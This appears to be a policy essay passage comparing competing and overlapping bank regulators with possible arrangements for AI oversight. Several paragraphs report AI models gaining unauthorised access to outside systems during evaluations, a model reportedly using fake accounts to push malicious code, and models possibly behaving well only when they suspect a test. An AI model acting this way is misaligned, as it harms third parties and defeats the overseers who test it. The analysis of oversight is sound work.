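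The city attorney had far less access to the bank than the OCC did, but was free to sue and had no continuing relationship with the bank to protect. The case is a good example of what Landau had in mind, because one part of the system acted when another did not. The lawsuit came more than five years after the complaints and followed a newspaper investigation.

Silicon Valley Bank had two supervisors from the start, the Federal Reserve and California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation. It collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review listed 31 open supervisory findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. It found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not made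 it fix known problems fast enough. California's review found much the same failings in the state's own supervision.

The problem was mainly a lack of follow-through, which adding a second supervisor could not solve. The two agencies also examined the bank largely together, so they were closer to a single supervisor than the law suggested. However, judging by such cases introduces some bias, because the successes of redundancy are harder to count than its failures. Nobody publishes a long official review when a second supervisor notices a problem early and the bank quietly fixes it.

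AI testing is a clear example of the follow-through problem. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI as partnering with companies, which use its findings to strengthen safeguards. This works as long as the company agrees with the finding and can afford the fix. Otherwise, adding another tester that can't compel the company to act would not help.

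### How independent AI testers are

Nobody has measured how much AI testers' errors overlap, but they probably overlap considerably, judging by the testers' methods, terms of access and recruitment.

Testers deliberately share tools. In June 2026 AISI released parts of its evaluation software for anyone to use, a month after it agreed with Australia's AI Safety Institute to collaborate on good practice in testing. Sharing tools saves small institutes a lot of work and makes results easier to compare, but a weakness in a shared test can reappear in every report based on it.

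Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how one fault can affect several evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four occasions when the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. If several overseers had relied on that partner, the same error would have affected them all.

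The same episode contains some of the best evidence for a second checker, because preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to find a gap in its own search before the review began. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. The search missed a group of records containing the fourth incident, which the company discovered only in August, while preparing files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

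Access terms can make an outside reviewer dependent on the developer's own view. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's account of how its models might behave badly when the stakes are high. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions and expect different terms in future. But a reviewer with only the developer's report can find a weak argument in it and has little chance of finding a fact that the developer missed, and two or three reviewers working this way would all have the same limitation.

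The field is also small, and people move between its employers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. Experience inside a developer helps people know where to look, but people with similar training may have similar ideas about which failures are plausible. A regulator with a background in, say, aviation accidents or bank fraud might think of others.

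Separate analyses of the same incident can reach different conclusions. Anthropic and AISI each investigated the July hacking incident, and both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they compared. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer models behaved better in the same situation. Training might have improved the models, or the models might have realised they were being tested. A single report could have settled on one explanation without mentioning the other.

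That disagreement concerns a problem for every overseer who relies on tests: the model may suspect it is being tested. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in December 2026 that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Developers face the same difficulty in their own tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43 percent of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits of this model, a reading of its internal states linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made. cheema complains that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

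A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would resemble Volkswagen's emissions software, even if nobody designed it to do so. Ten testing institutes might then all miss the same failure that one would. Volkswagen's cheating was discovered when someone measured the cars' emissions in ordinary use. The nearest equivalents for AI are incident reports, records of what models do for real customers, and reports from employees who can safely speak to a regulator. California, New York and Illinois collect some of this evidence, so their offices may help detect more failures than another testing centre would, even though none of them can examine a model.

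## Whether firms pick the lightest regulator

Other overseers provide no backup when a developer can choose just one, and the obvious fear is that it will choose the most lenient. That fear depends on four premises:

1. The firm can choose its overseer.
2. It gains more from a lighter overseer than it spends on switching.
3. It wants leniency more than anything else an overseer can offer.
4. Overseers gain from attracting firms, so they loosen their standards to do it.

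If the first three are true, firms end up under the lightest overseer that already exists, and this outcome is stable, though it may be bad. In the earlier example with standards of 3, 5 and 8, firms would end up under the overseer with a standard of 3.

If overseers also gain from attracting firms, they start lowering their standards to compete. The overseer with a standard of 5 cuts it to 2 to win firms back, and the one with a standard of 3 responds by cutting its own to 1. Even a firm that never switches overseers gets lighter treatment, because its overseer has lowered its standard to keep the firm.

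Competition can also lower standards at firms whose own regulators have not changed their rules. Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, studied American mortgages after the OCC exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. National banks then made many more loans with penalties for early repayment, or with payments too small to cover the interest, so that the debt grew. In counties where these banks already had a large share of the market, lenders under other regulators also used such terms more, to the extent state law allowed. An AI developer under a strict regulator might likewise cut its testing short because a rival under a lighter one was releasing models sooner.

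### Competition in laxity

The best-known warning that regulators may loosen oversight to keep their firms is Burns (1974), *Maintaining the Soundness of Our Banking System*, a speech that Federal Reserve chair Arthur Burns gave to a convention of bankers. The two largest bank failures in American history until then had occurred in the preceding year. The OCC supervised national banks, the Federal Reserve supervised state-chartered banks that chose to become its members, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervised the other insured state banks. Burns said that this division among three federal agencies fostered "competition in laxity", a phrase already in use, and reminded the bankers that agencies are "sometimes played off against one another".

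Burns thought that agencies competed by delaying corrective action as well as by relaxing limits. An agency can keep all its rules and still be lenient if it takes a year to enforce them.

The speech gives no example of a bank that changed agencies to get lighter treatment. Burns worried that banks' capital and reserves had fallen from almost 9 percent of their assets in 1960 to about 6.5 percent in 1973, but he attributed the fall directly to the banks' rapid growth, and partly to inflation. He also had an interest in the matter, since state banks could leave the Federal Reserve. Burns accepted that competition among regulators may once have been useful for loosening overcautious rules left from the Great Depression. But he saw no reason to let banks keep choosing their regulators, and he leaned towards a substantial reorganisation.

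### The dispute over corporate charters

Lawyers were having much the same argument about company law. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and its shareholders. Most large companies choose Delaware. Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, calculates that between 1966 and 2000 Delaware drew an average of 17 percent of its tax revenue from incorporations.

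The law professor William Cary argued in 1974 that managers choose where a company incorporates, so states compete in a "race for the bottom" by writing laws that favour managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that managers cannot ignore shareholders for long. If a state's law lets managers exploit investors, companies incorporated there will have to pay more to raise money, and their share prices will fall. They may then fail, or be bought by another company that replaces the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose laws that investors like, and states should compete to offer them.

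Romano points out that Cary and Winter agreed about most of the mechanism. Both assumed that companies can move cheaply and that states want the revenue, but they disagreed about whose wishes determine where a company moves.

The share-price evidence partly supports both Cary and Winter. Rosen (2001), in *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?*, notes that share prices have on average risen slightly or hardly changed when companies moved to another state, which is hard to reconcile with Cary's view that such moves hurt investors. But prices fell when states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Those laws seem to have favored managers, and they weakened one of the threats that Winter expected to keep managers in line.

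Delaware shows how a jurisdiction may respond when firms leave. In January 2024 a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and Tesla later reincorporated in Texas. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) counts a net loss of 11 large public companies from the start of 2024 to mid-2025, after a net gain of four in the previous two years. In 2025 Delaware passed SB 21, which made it easier for deals involving a company's directors or controlling shareholder to survive a lawsuit. The state's supreme court upheld the law in February 2026, according to The Legal 500's *"DExit" in Review*.

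This is fairly good evidence that a government that depends on firms for revenue will change its rules to keep them. It doesn't show that the new rules are worse for shareholders, and the exodus is easy to exaggerate. Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal (2026) find that Delaware still attracts far more incorporations than it loses. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that the main pressure on the state comes from the federal government anyway, because Congress can take over any issue that becomes important enough.

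Winter's optimism also depends on the people harmed having influence over the company, which is a serious limit for AI. Shareholders who suffer under a bad corporate law can punish the company by paying less for its shares, because it needs their money. Romano accordingly finds no significant harm to outsiders from corporate law. A dangerous AI model could injure people who have never bought anything from its developer or invested in it, and who therefore have no such influence. Rosen gives an example from pollution. For many years Britain did not control sulphur from its power stations, because the wind carried most of the damage to continental Europe.

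### Whether bank regulators really compete

In *The Dual Banking System* (1977), Kenneth Scott viewed competition between bank regulators more favorably than Burns did. He treated the agencies as something like firms that sell different brands of regulation and care about their market share. A bank with an unreasonable supervisor could switch to another, so no agency could become too oppressive.

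Scott thought competition would push agencies to let banks enter new lines of business, but would leave safety rules, such as the amount of capital a bank must hold, roughly where they were. An agency that raised its safety standards alone would lose banks to the others, while one that lowered them alone would get the blame if banks then failed.

That is reassuring only while the risks stay the same. If AI models become more dangerous each year, an overseer that is afraid to raise its standards gives less protection each year, even if it never lowers them.

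Scott's main example was James Saxon, who ran the OCC from 1961 to 1966 and granted national charters much more freely than his predecessors. More state banks converted, and the other agencies responded. But Scott thought such a shift would settle at a new balance rather than continue until one agency had no banks left. He also found that agencies react more strongly to losing banks than to the chance of gaining them, and he considered Saxon unusual.

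Butler and Macey (1988), in *The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System*, argued that regulators competed little for banks. An ordinary company could choose among 51 bodies of corporate law, but a bank could get a charter only from the federal government or its own state. Switching required the new regulator's approval, though not the old one's. Getting a new bank charter often took a year or more, and the decision was unpredictable. A large state bank that converted might also be fairly small among national banks and have less influence over its supervisor.

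The federal government could also cancel any advantage a state offered. The Federal Reserve required its members to hold part of their deposits as reserves in accounts that paid no interest, while many states let banks hold reserves in interest-bearing securities. By the late 1970s, banks were leaving the Federal Reserve at a record rate. In 1980 Congress applied the federal requirement to all banks, whereas ordinary competition would have led the Federal Reserve to lower it. A 1987 law did much the same for certain limits on banks' ties to securities firms.

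The reserves episode seems to support only part of Butler and Macey's case. Banks could choose, the saving was worth the trouble, and they left for lighter rules, as the shopping argument predicts. A legislature stopped a general decline by taking the choice away. State regulators of AI developers are in a similar position because Congress could override them all, but it could do so with a weak rule as easily as with a strict one.

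Butler and Macey did not oppose competition in principle. They listed four conditions under which competition between jurisdictions produces good law:

- firms can move at fairly low cost;
- each jurisdiction is free to write whatever laws it wants;
- all the consequences of a jurisdiction's laws fall inside it;
- lawmakers react when bad laws cost them population, revenue or market share.

Banking failed the third condition because of deposit insurance. The FDIC charged banks a fixed premium regardless of risk. A state that let its banks take more risk therefore got the extra lending and profits, while banks across the country shared the cost of failures. Butler and Macey concluded that real competition under that system would have been the competition in laxity that Burns feared. They wanted premiums to rise with a bank's risk, so that a careless state would make its own banks more expensive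 to run.

Economists have since looked for such races in other fields. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, reviewed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance. A race requires firms to move in response to regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that both are rare. Local politics usually produces a mixture of rules, and firms settle where the rules suit them. When rules converge, the cause is more often imitation or deliberate agreement than a race. *The Race to the Middle* adds that companies often want rules they already know, and that states with mainstream rules run less risk of federal intervention.

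A general race to the bottom is therefore a poor default prediction. But even if regulators don't compete to loosen their rules, firms can still settle under the lightest existing regulator, and for a very dangerous technology that alone could be a serious problem.

### What else a firm might want

Companies pay higher fees to incorporate in Delaware than in other states, partly because an expert court makes its law predictable. A developer may likewise want a strict regulator because approval from a lenient one would not impress a hospital or a bank. Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2024), in *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, cite a theoretical model from 2009 in which banks prefer skilled regulators to unskilled ones.

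A firm may also choose a regulator for its expertise. The economist Charles Tiebout suggested in 1956 that people choose among towns by the mix of services each offers, and Rosen applies the idea to banks. One regulator may understand a particular kind of loan better than the others, so a bank that moves into that business might change regulators. An AI company that moved into medical products could have a similar reason to prefer an agency that employed doctors.

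A firm may also switch regulators to escape a difficult examiner. Rosen suggests that some examiners want a "quiet life", with little work and little career risk, so they make trouble for any bank that changes its business and gives them more to check. Leaving such an examiner does not harm the public, and may benefit it if the change makes the bank safer. Rosen's evidence from actual switches favoured the specialist and quiet-life explanations over a race to the bottom.

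These motives are hard to tell apart from outside. A firm that leaves a strict regulator will probably call it slow or arbitrary, and will sometimes be right. Rosen compared banks' risk and returns before and after they switched. If a bank took more risk without earning more, it had more likely moved for lax oversight. If its returns improved without extra risk, it had probably found a regulator that suited it better. A similar test for AI developers could compare serious incidents before and after a move, but these may be too rare to reveal the motive.

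### What a 30-day delay is worth

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a new model would add 5 percent to that, and one overseer would delay the model's release by 30 days. Under these assumptions, the model would bring in $2.5 billion a year, or about $6.85 million a day, so the developer could gain roughly $205 million in revenue by choosing an overseer without the delay. This estimate leaves out the cost of switching and any loss of trust.

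The figure could easily be too high. If running the model uses up half of the extra revenue, the loss is closer to $103 million. The calculation also assumes that a successor will replace the model on a fixed date. If the successor is also delayed by 30 days, the developer has mostly postponed its income rather than lost it. But if a rival releases first and permanently takes 1 percent of the developer's existing business, the cost rises by $500 million a year.

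Switching regulators is more attractive when the benefit recurs. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026), Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman suggest treating Delaware's yearly fee as a payment that continues forever, so that avoiding it can justify the one-time expense of leaving. If the AI developer releases one such model every year and discounts future money by 10 percent a year, avoiding the delay permanently is worth about $2 billion.

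But $205 million is only about 0.4 percent of the developer's $50 billion in revenue. If customers who account for more than that share of revenue left because they distrusted the lighter overseer, the developer would lose money by switching. Large companies and governments buy a lot of AI, and some of them might well care who had tested it. The gain is therefore enough to tempt a developer only if its customers don't care about oversight.

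An overseer that ran identical tests in five days instead of 30 would save the developer the same sum, about $171 million. Most of the gain from finding a lax overseer therefore comes from speed, and a well-staffed agency could offer much of that gain without lowering its standard.

### What an AI agency gains from a developer's goodwill

Agencies that charter banks depend on the banks' fees, so they have a reason to keep the banks happy. Rosen reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget when Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after its 1995 merger with Chemical Bank.

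Congress funds CAISI, so the agency loses no income when a developer leaves. But CAISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, so it depends on developers' goodwill. In May 2026 it had agreements with five companies, and losing one would hurt it much more than losing Chase hurt the OCC. It would also have less to show Congress when it next asked for money. CAISI already works with all the leading American developers, so it has several to lose and almost none to gain. Scott found that agencies respond most strongly in that situation.

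A testing centre has no binding rules to relax, but it might be lax in other ways, such as shortening a test, softening the wording of a report or agreeing not to look at a sensitive subject. Outsiders would find this much harder to notice than a lower capital requirement for banks. Scott thought fear of blame restrained bank regulators, and it might restrain the centre too, but an agency that cannot stop a release can always say that someone else made the decision.

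Developers also have reasons to keep taking part, including fear that refusing would lead to compulsory testing. If the centre had the power to demand access, it would depend much less on developers' cooperation, because they could no longer end the testing by withdrawing consent.

Governments often ask regulators to help an industry grow, which gives regulators a reason to be lenient. Cañón Salazar and colleagues model two countries whose regulators care about both growth and the cost of bank failures. Only some banks can move abroad, but all can threaten to, and the regulators cannot tell which threats are real. If the regulator that already cares more about growth starts to care even more about it, standards need not fall, because the more cautious regulator stops competing for banks that it would probably lose. If the more cautious regulator starts to care more about growth, both are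 more likely to loosen their standards.

Neither regulator lowers its standard to the level that banks would choose for themselves, because each bears the cost of failures among the banks it attracts. A country that attracted AI developers with light rules might bear only a small part of the harm their models did elsewhere, and so would have less reason to stop loosening its rules.

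## What happened when American banks could change regulator

American banks have long been able to choose their supervisors, which all grade banks on the same scale. Economists can therefore check whether banks move to more lenient supervisors, and whether supervisors are lenient with the banks that switch to them.

### How a bank chooses its supervisor

A commercial bank's main federal supervisor depends on its charter and whether it belongs to the Federal Reserve System. National banks must belong, while state banks can choose.

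| Type of bank | Source of charter | Main federal supervisor | State supervisor too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC | No |
| State member bank | A state | Federal Reserve | Yes |
| State non-member bank | A state | FDIC | Yes |

The FDIC insures deposits at all three. Until 2011 a fourth federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), oversaw thrifts, which are savings institutions that lend mainly for housing.

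A state bank has two supervisors and must satisfy both, but it can leave both at once by taking a national charter. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, reports that the new regulator usually took 15 to 30 days to approve a switch. Approval could take longer if the regulator examined the bank first, which it generally did not do for strong, well-managed banks. Since 2009, regulators and Congress have made it harder for troubled banks to switch.

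The OCC and the states charge the banks they supervise, so they gain or lose revenue when a bank changes regulator. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for examinations. Under the 2012 fee schedules given in Rezende (2014), *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, a bank with $100 million in assets would have paid the OCC about $49,300 a year, New York about $37,700 and California about $28,600. When JPMorgan Chase took a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue.

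After an examination, the supervisor gives the bank an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Bankers call this the CAMELS rating, after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Regulators regard a bank rated 1 or 2 as fundamentally sound, but a bank rated 3 gets more frequent examinations, often pays higher fees, and usually has to make an informal commitment to fix its problems. At 4 or 5, the regulator normally takes formal action, such as ordering the bank to stop a practice or removing its managers. A poor rating can also raise the bank's deposit insurance premium and make a merger harder. A lenient examiner is therefore worth money to a bank even if every agency has the same written rules.

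### Why banks moved, and how they did afterwards

Rosen counted 2,298 times that a bank changed its main federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003, an average of 85 a year. Almost 11 percent of banks switched at least once, and fewer than 1 percent more than once. About a third of the switches followed a merger, often because the merging banks had different supervisors and had to settle on one. Rosen left these switches out of the main analysis because the cost of combining two banks can depress profits for years.

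Bank managers usually gave commercial reasons for switching regulator. Chase Manhattan changed the supervisor of its Delaware bank in 1990 so that the bank could sell insurance, and HSBC's American bank changed its charter in 2004 to expand more easily across the country. Smaller banks within a group were especially likely to switch if the group's largest bank had a different type of charter, which suggests that some groups wanted to deal with fewer regulators.

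The banks that switched regulator showed no obvious signs of trouble beforehand. Their average return on assets was 0.93 percent, the same as at banks that never switched. They had slightly less shareholders' equity, 8.7 percent of assets compared with 9.2 percent, but they wrote off fewer bad loans.

Rosen then compared the banks that moved with otherwise similar banks that stayed. Between the year before a move and five years after it, the movers' return on assets rose by 0.09 percentage points relative to the other banks, nearly a tenth of the average return. Their cushion of shareholders' money against losses shrank by almost half a percentage point, but their returns did not become more volatile relative to their size.

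Returns rose by an average of 0.21 percentage points at banks that changed regulator after 1991, but did not change significantly at banks that moved earlier. Rosen took the later rise as a sign of healthy competition, in which regulators specialise and banks find one that suits their business. Rosen had reached much the same conclusion in *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003). However, Rosen notes that a 2002 study by Whalen found lower returns and higher risk at banks that changed charters.

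Higher profits are good for a bank's owners, but the public cares more about whether the bank fails. Banks that switched regulator failed less often than Rosen's model predicted from their condition in the year they moved. Of those that moved between 1977 and 2001, 1.46 percent failed within five years, compared with a predicted 1.82 percent. For moves between 1992 and 2001, the actual rate was 0.17 percent and the predicted rate was 0.30 percent.

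The later figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Rosen counted only 1,028 moves in those ten years, including mergers, so a failure rate of 0.17 percent can represent only one failed bank. Lenient supervision may also do little visible harm until the economy worsens, and very few banks of any kind failed in those years. The data end well before the 2008 financial crisis.

One of Rosen's own tests also points the other way. Banks that moved after 1991 were more likely to fail than banks that looked equally healthy after the move. Rosen suggests that this comparison is too strict because the banks had become more profitable since moving, so the test compared them with stronger banks than they used to resemble. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if their accounts had begun to overstate their health.

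### Better ratings from a new supervisor

Rezende tested whether supervisors rate banks too generously when those banks switch to them. The study used on-site examinations from 1993 to 2012 of banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. It covered only switches between national and state charters, because these replace every supervisor that examines the bank.

In the raw figures, about a third of national banks with a rating of 3 received an upgrade at their next examination if they kept their charter, compared with about two thirds of those that moved to a state charter. Among state banks with a 3, about a third of those that stayed received an upgrade, compared with about half of those that moved.

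These figures don't prove that moving improved the ratings. Regulators should turn away unsafe applicants, so the banks allowed to move may be healthier than the rest. A bank may also move to an agency that views its kind of business more favorably and would have rated it just as highly before the move.

To separate these explanations, Rezende used fees, calculating what each bank would pay each chartering authority if fees depended only on the bank's size. Differences in these fees could make a bank move but had nothing to do with how safe it was. The method works better when a fee schedule contains sudden jumps. In New York in 2012, for example, the annual fee rose from about $13,000 to about $36,700 when a bank's assets passed $50 million. The OCC charged a bank of that size about $30,900. A New York bank that grew slightly past $50 million therefore had a new reason to prefer a national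 charter, although it was probably no riskier than before. If banks that move for such reasons also get better ratings, the move itself is the likely cause.

Fees affected which regulator banks chose. When the OCC's fees rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation) relative to the states', the share of national banks switching regulator each year rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent. When the OCC's fees fell by a similar amount relative to the states', the share of state banks switching rose from 0.3 to 0.9 percent.

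Rezende estimated that switching charters cut a bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse to almost zero, from about 12 percent for national banks that moved to a state charter and about 14 percent for state banks that moved to a national one.

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. A simpler model that ignored fees gave reductions of 7 and 9 percentage points, and Rezende attributes most of the difference to the mathematical form of the two models. Rezende also had to assume that states' fee schedules from 2013 applied in every earlier year, which they did not. Not all banks got more lenient treatment from their new supervisors, since state banks with the top rating of 1 were more likely to drop to a 2 if they switched regulator, although that drop has very little effect on a bank.

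Rezende then checked the result against bank failures. If new supervisors give flattering ratings, banks that have moved should fail more often than other banks with the same rating, and they did. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had changed charter in the previous four years were about three times as likely as the others to fail by the end of 2012. Among banks rated 2, those that had changed charter were about 50 percent more likely to fail. In a fuller statistical model covering failures from 1998 to 2012, the estimated yearly risk of failure was 0.74 percent for banks that had recently moved and 0.27 percent for the others.

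When Rezende left the ratings out of the model, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Banks that moved were riskier than their ratings suggested, but there was no clear evidence that they were riskier than banks in general. Rezende does not conclude that moving made them fail, but their ratings seem to have been a worse warning of trouble than usual.

### Three banks that moved and failed

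A new supervisor may be generous on purpose, but Rezende describes cases where other things went wrong. The three banks below all failed in 2009.

Colonial Bank changed regulators three times. It joined the Federal Reserve as a state bank in 1997, switched to a national charter in 2003, and returned to a state charter in 2008 without rejoining the Federal Reserve. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, had rated it 2 in 2007 but was preparing to downgrade it when it left. The OCC believed the bank left because of OCC examiners' findings.

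Silverton Bank took a national charter in August 2007. OCC examiners had found significant weaknesses a few months earlier, but the OCC accepted the bank and kept its rating at 2. The OCC's first full examination came in June 2008, 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last one, although the rules allowed no more than 12. The OCC then downgraded the bank straight from 2 to 5. The Treasury's auditors concluded that the OCC should have postponed the move until the bank had dealt with its weaknesses.

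Vineyard Bank returned to a national charter in 2006, also with a rating of 2. An OCC official later said the agency had not known about some steps the previous regulators had taken to deal with problems at the bank. Knowing about them would have affected the rating.

A bank that changes supervisor can escape a bad rating because the new supervisor wants its business, is slow to examine it, or did not receive the old supervisor's findings. Better record-keeping would help with the last problem even if the agencies were not competing. An AI developer that changed testers would have the same advantage if the new tester did not receive the old one's findings.

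### The same bank under two examiners

It is hard to tell whether one supervisor is more lenient than another by comparing the banks they oversee, because the banks chose their supervisors. If the OCC's banks have worse ratings than a state's, the OCC may be stricter or its banks may be weaker.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares state and federal supervision of the same state-chartered banks. Under a 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork, state and federal examiners take turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule determines which of them comes next, regardless of the bank's preference or current condition. This is close to the ideal comparison, in which two supervisors would examine the same bank independently at the same time.

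If a bank's rating regularly falls on federal visits and recovers on state visits, the examiners must be judging it differently, because there is no reason for the bank's health to worsen whenever it is the federal examiners' turn. Comparing the bank with itself across visits also removes the effect of its choice of charter.

From 1996 to 2010, the period the study covered, state-chartered banks made up about 80 percent of commercial banks and held 38 percent of commercial bank assets. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners made the rest. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69 percent. The Federal Reserve was especially strict. It made 73 percent of the downgrades at the banks it shared with the states, while the FDIC made 60 percent at the banks it shared with them.

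State examiners also made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal examiners' downgrades. The gap was widest for the quality of management, which probably leaves the most room for an examiner's judgement. The federal share of downgrades was higher in an earlier draft by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), at 76 percent for the Federal Reserve and 65 percent for the FDIC, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

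When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits, but their lending grew at about the same rate. Some of these changes began two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, because the banks knew they were coming. The true gap between the examiners may therefore be larger than the gap in their ratings.

### Whether the stricter examiners were right

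The states with the most lenient examiners, relative to federal ones, had higher rates of bank failure, and their banks had repaid less of the government aid they received in the 2008 crisis. The FDIC also got worse prices in those states when it sold the assets of troubled banks. This suggests that the state examiners were too lenient, rather than that the federal examiners were too strict.

The pattern also held for individual banks. If federal examiners had been much harsher on a bank than state examiners, the bank was more likely to later receive a rating of 4 or 5. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap was associated with a 40 percent increase in that likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove the leniency caused the trouble, and that the right number of struggling banks is not zero. Still, the evidence suggests that the federal examiners were usually noticing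 real problems.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at why state examiners were softer, and found that the local economy mattered most. A typical rise in a state's unemployment widened the gap by about half, probably because state officials did not want to put local jobs and lending at risk. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. The researchers found no sign that examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of a job in finance. States whose examiners often moved into the industry were stricter, perhaps because they had better examiners.

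A state with many AI companies may hesitate to act against them for the same reason. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, is the obvious example. The pressure not to act would probably be strongest when the industry was already in trouble.

### What rotation can and cannot reveal about choice

The rotation study shows that two agencies can apply the same rules differently. It is often mentioned alongside research on banks that change regulators, but the banks in this study did not choose who examined them next, and no agency gained a bank by giving it a good rating on a particular visit. The study therefore doesn't show that banks move to the softer agency, or that agencies become softer to attract them.

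A few of the study's findings concern banks' choice of regulator. More new banks opened in states where examiners were more lenient. State examiners were also softer on large banks, which pay higher fees and can more easily afford to switch regulators. But large banks also employ more people locally and are harder to examine, so fear of losing them is only one possible reason for the leniency.

The start of rotation was also a test of overlapping supervision, because state and federal examiners had both overseen these banks in every period before then. Agarwal and colleagues compared ratings in the two years before and after the change, using similar national banks and thrifts as a control group. Ratings became more lenient once the examiners started taking turns, and the banks reported fewer bad loans.

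A firm that must satisfy several overseers therefore faces the strictest standard only while the strictest overseer keeps examining it. If overseers take turns to save money, the firm gets periods of lighter supervision without choosing its overseer, and problems have longer to grow before the strictest one returns.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, concluded in 2011 that some institutions had changed regulators to get more lenient treatment. Its best-known example is Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, which moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2007.

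The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and the number of thrifts had been shrinking for years. It also openly favored deregulation, and in 2003 its director took a chainsaw to a stack of regulations at a press event. A bank that wanted a sympathetic supervisor could easily have identified the OTS as one.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve had supervised Countrywide. According to the commission's account, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, the OCC was paying closer attention to the company's property appraisals. The Federal Reserve had also raised concerns about option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. In March 2007 Countrywide's bank became a thrift, and the company came under the OTS.

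This is strong evidence that a large firm looked for a lighter supervisor and found one. It is much weaker evidence of the harm the OTS did, because Countrywide had made most of its bad loans while the stricter agencies were in charge. It ran short of money in August 2007, only five months after the switch, and agreed in January 2008 to sell itself to Bank of America.

Washington Mutual is better evidence of how the OTS supervised banks, because the OTS had overseen it for years. A Senate investigation reported in 2011 that the bank provided 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. In an email, the OTS director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the agency did not make the bank fix them, as also happened at Silicon Valley Bank fifteen years later. The OTS kept Washington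 Mutual's rating at 2 until early 2008.

Washington Mutual had a second overseer, the FDIC, which insured its deposits. The FDIC wanted to lower the bank's rating, but the OTS resisted and restricted the FDIC's access to the bank's records. The bank failed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history. Agarwal and colleagues note that the failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not bought the bank.

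The OTS went further at IndyMac, a California thrift that failed in July 2008, where a senior official helped hide a problem rather than just missing it. The Treasury's inspector general found that the official had let IndyMac record $18 million it received in May as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category on paper and spared it some restrictions.

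The insurance group AIG came under the OTS less directly, by owning a small savings bank. This made the OTS the supervisor of the whole group, including a subsidiary that sold protection against losses on mortgage investments. That business nearly destroyed AIG in September 2008, and the Federal Reserve had to lend the group $85 billion. A former OTS director told the commission that even then he had no idea how large the liabilities were. The OTS specialised in home loans, but it was supervising a global financial company because of a tiny part of that company's business. AI laws that assign a company to a regulator because of one product could produce a similar mismatch.

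The OTS's record looks terrible partly because of the business thrifts were in. The law required them to concentrate on housing, so a collapse in house prices would have hurt them under any supervisor. Citigroup and Wachovia, whose main banks the OCC supervised, also got into serious trouble. Investigators looked most closely at failed institutions, where they were most likely to find bad supervision.

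### What changed under stricter supervisors

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the next year the OCC and the FDIC took over supervision of its thrifts, about 10 percent of all American deposit-taking institutions. Because the thrifts had not asked to move, they are a useful comparison with the banks that chose to switch regulator.

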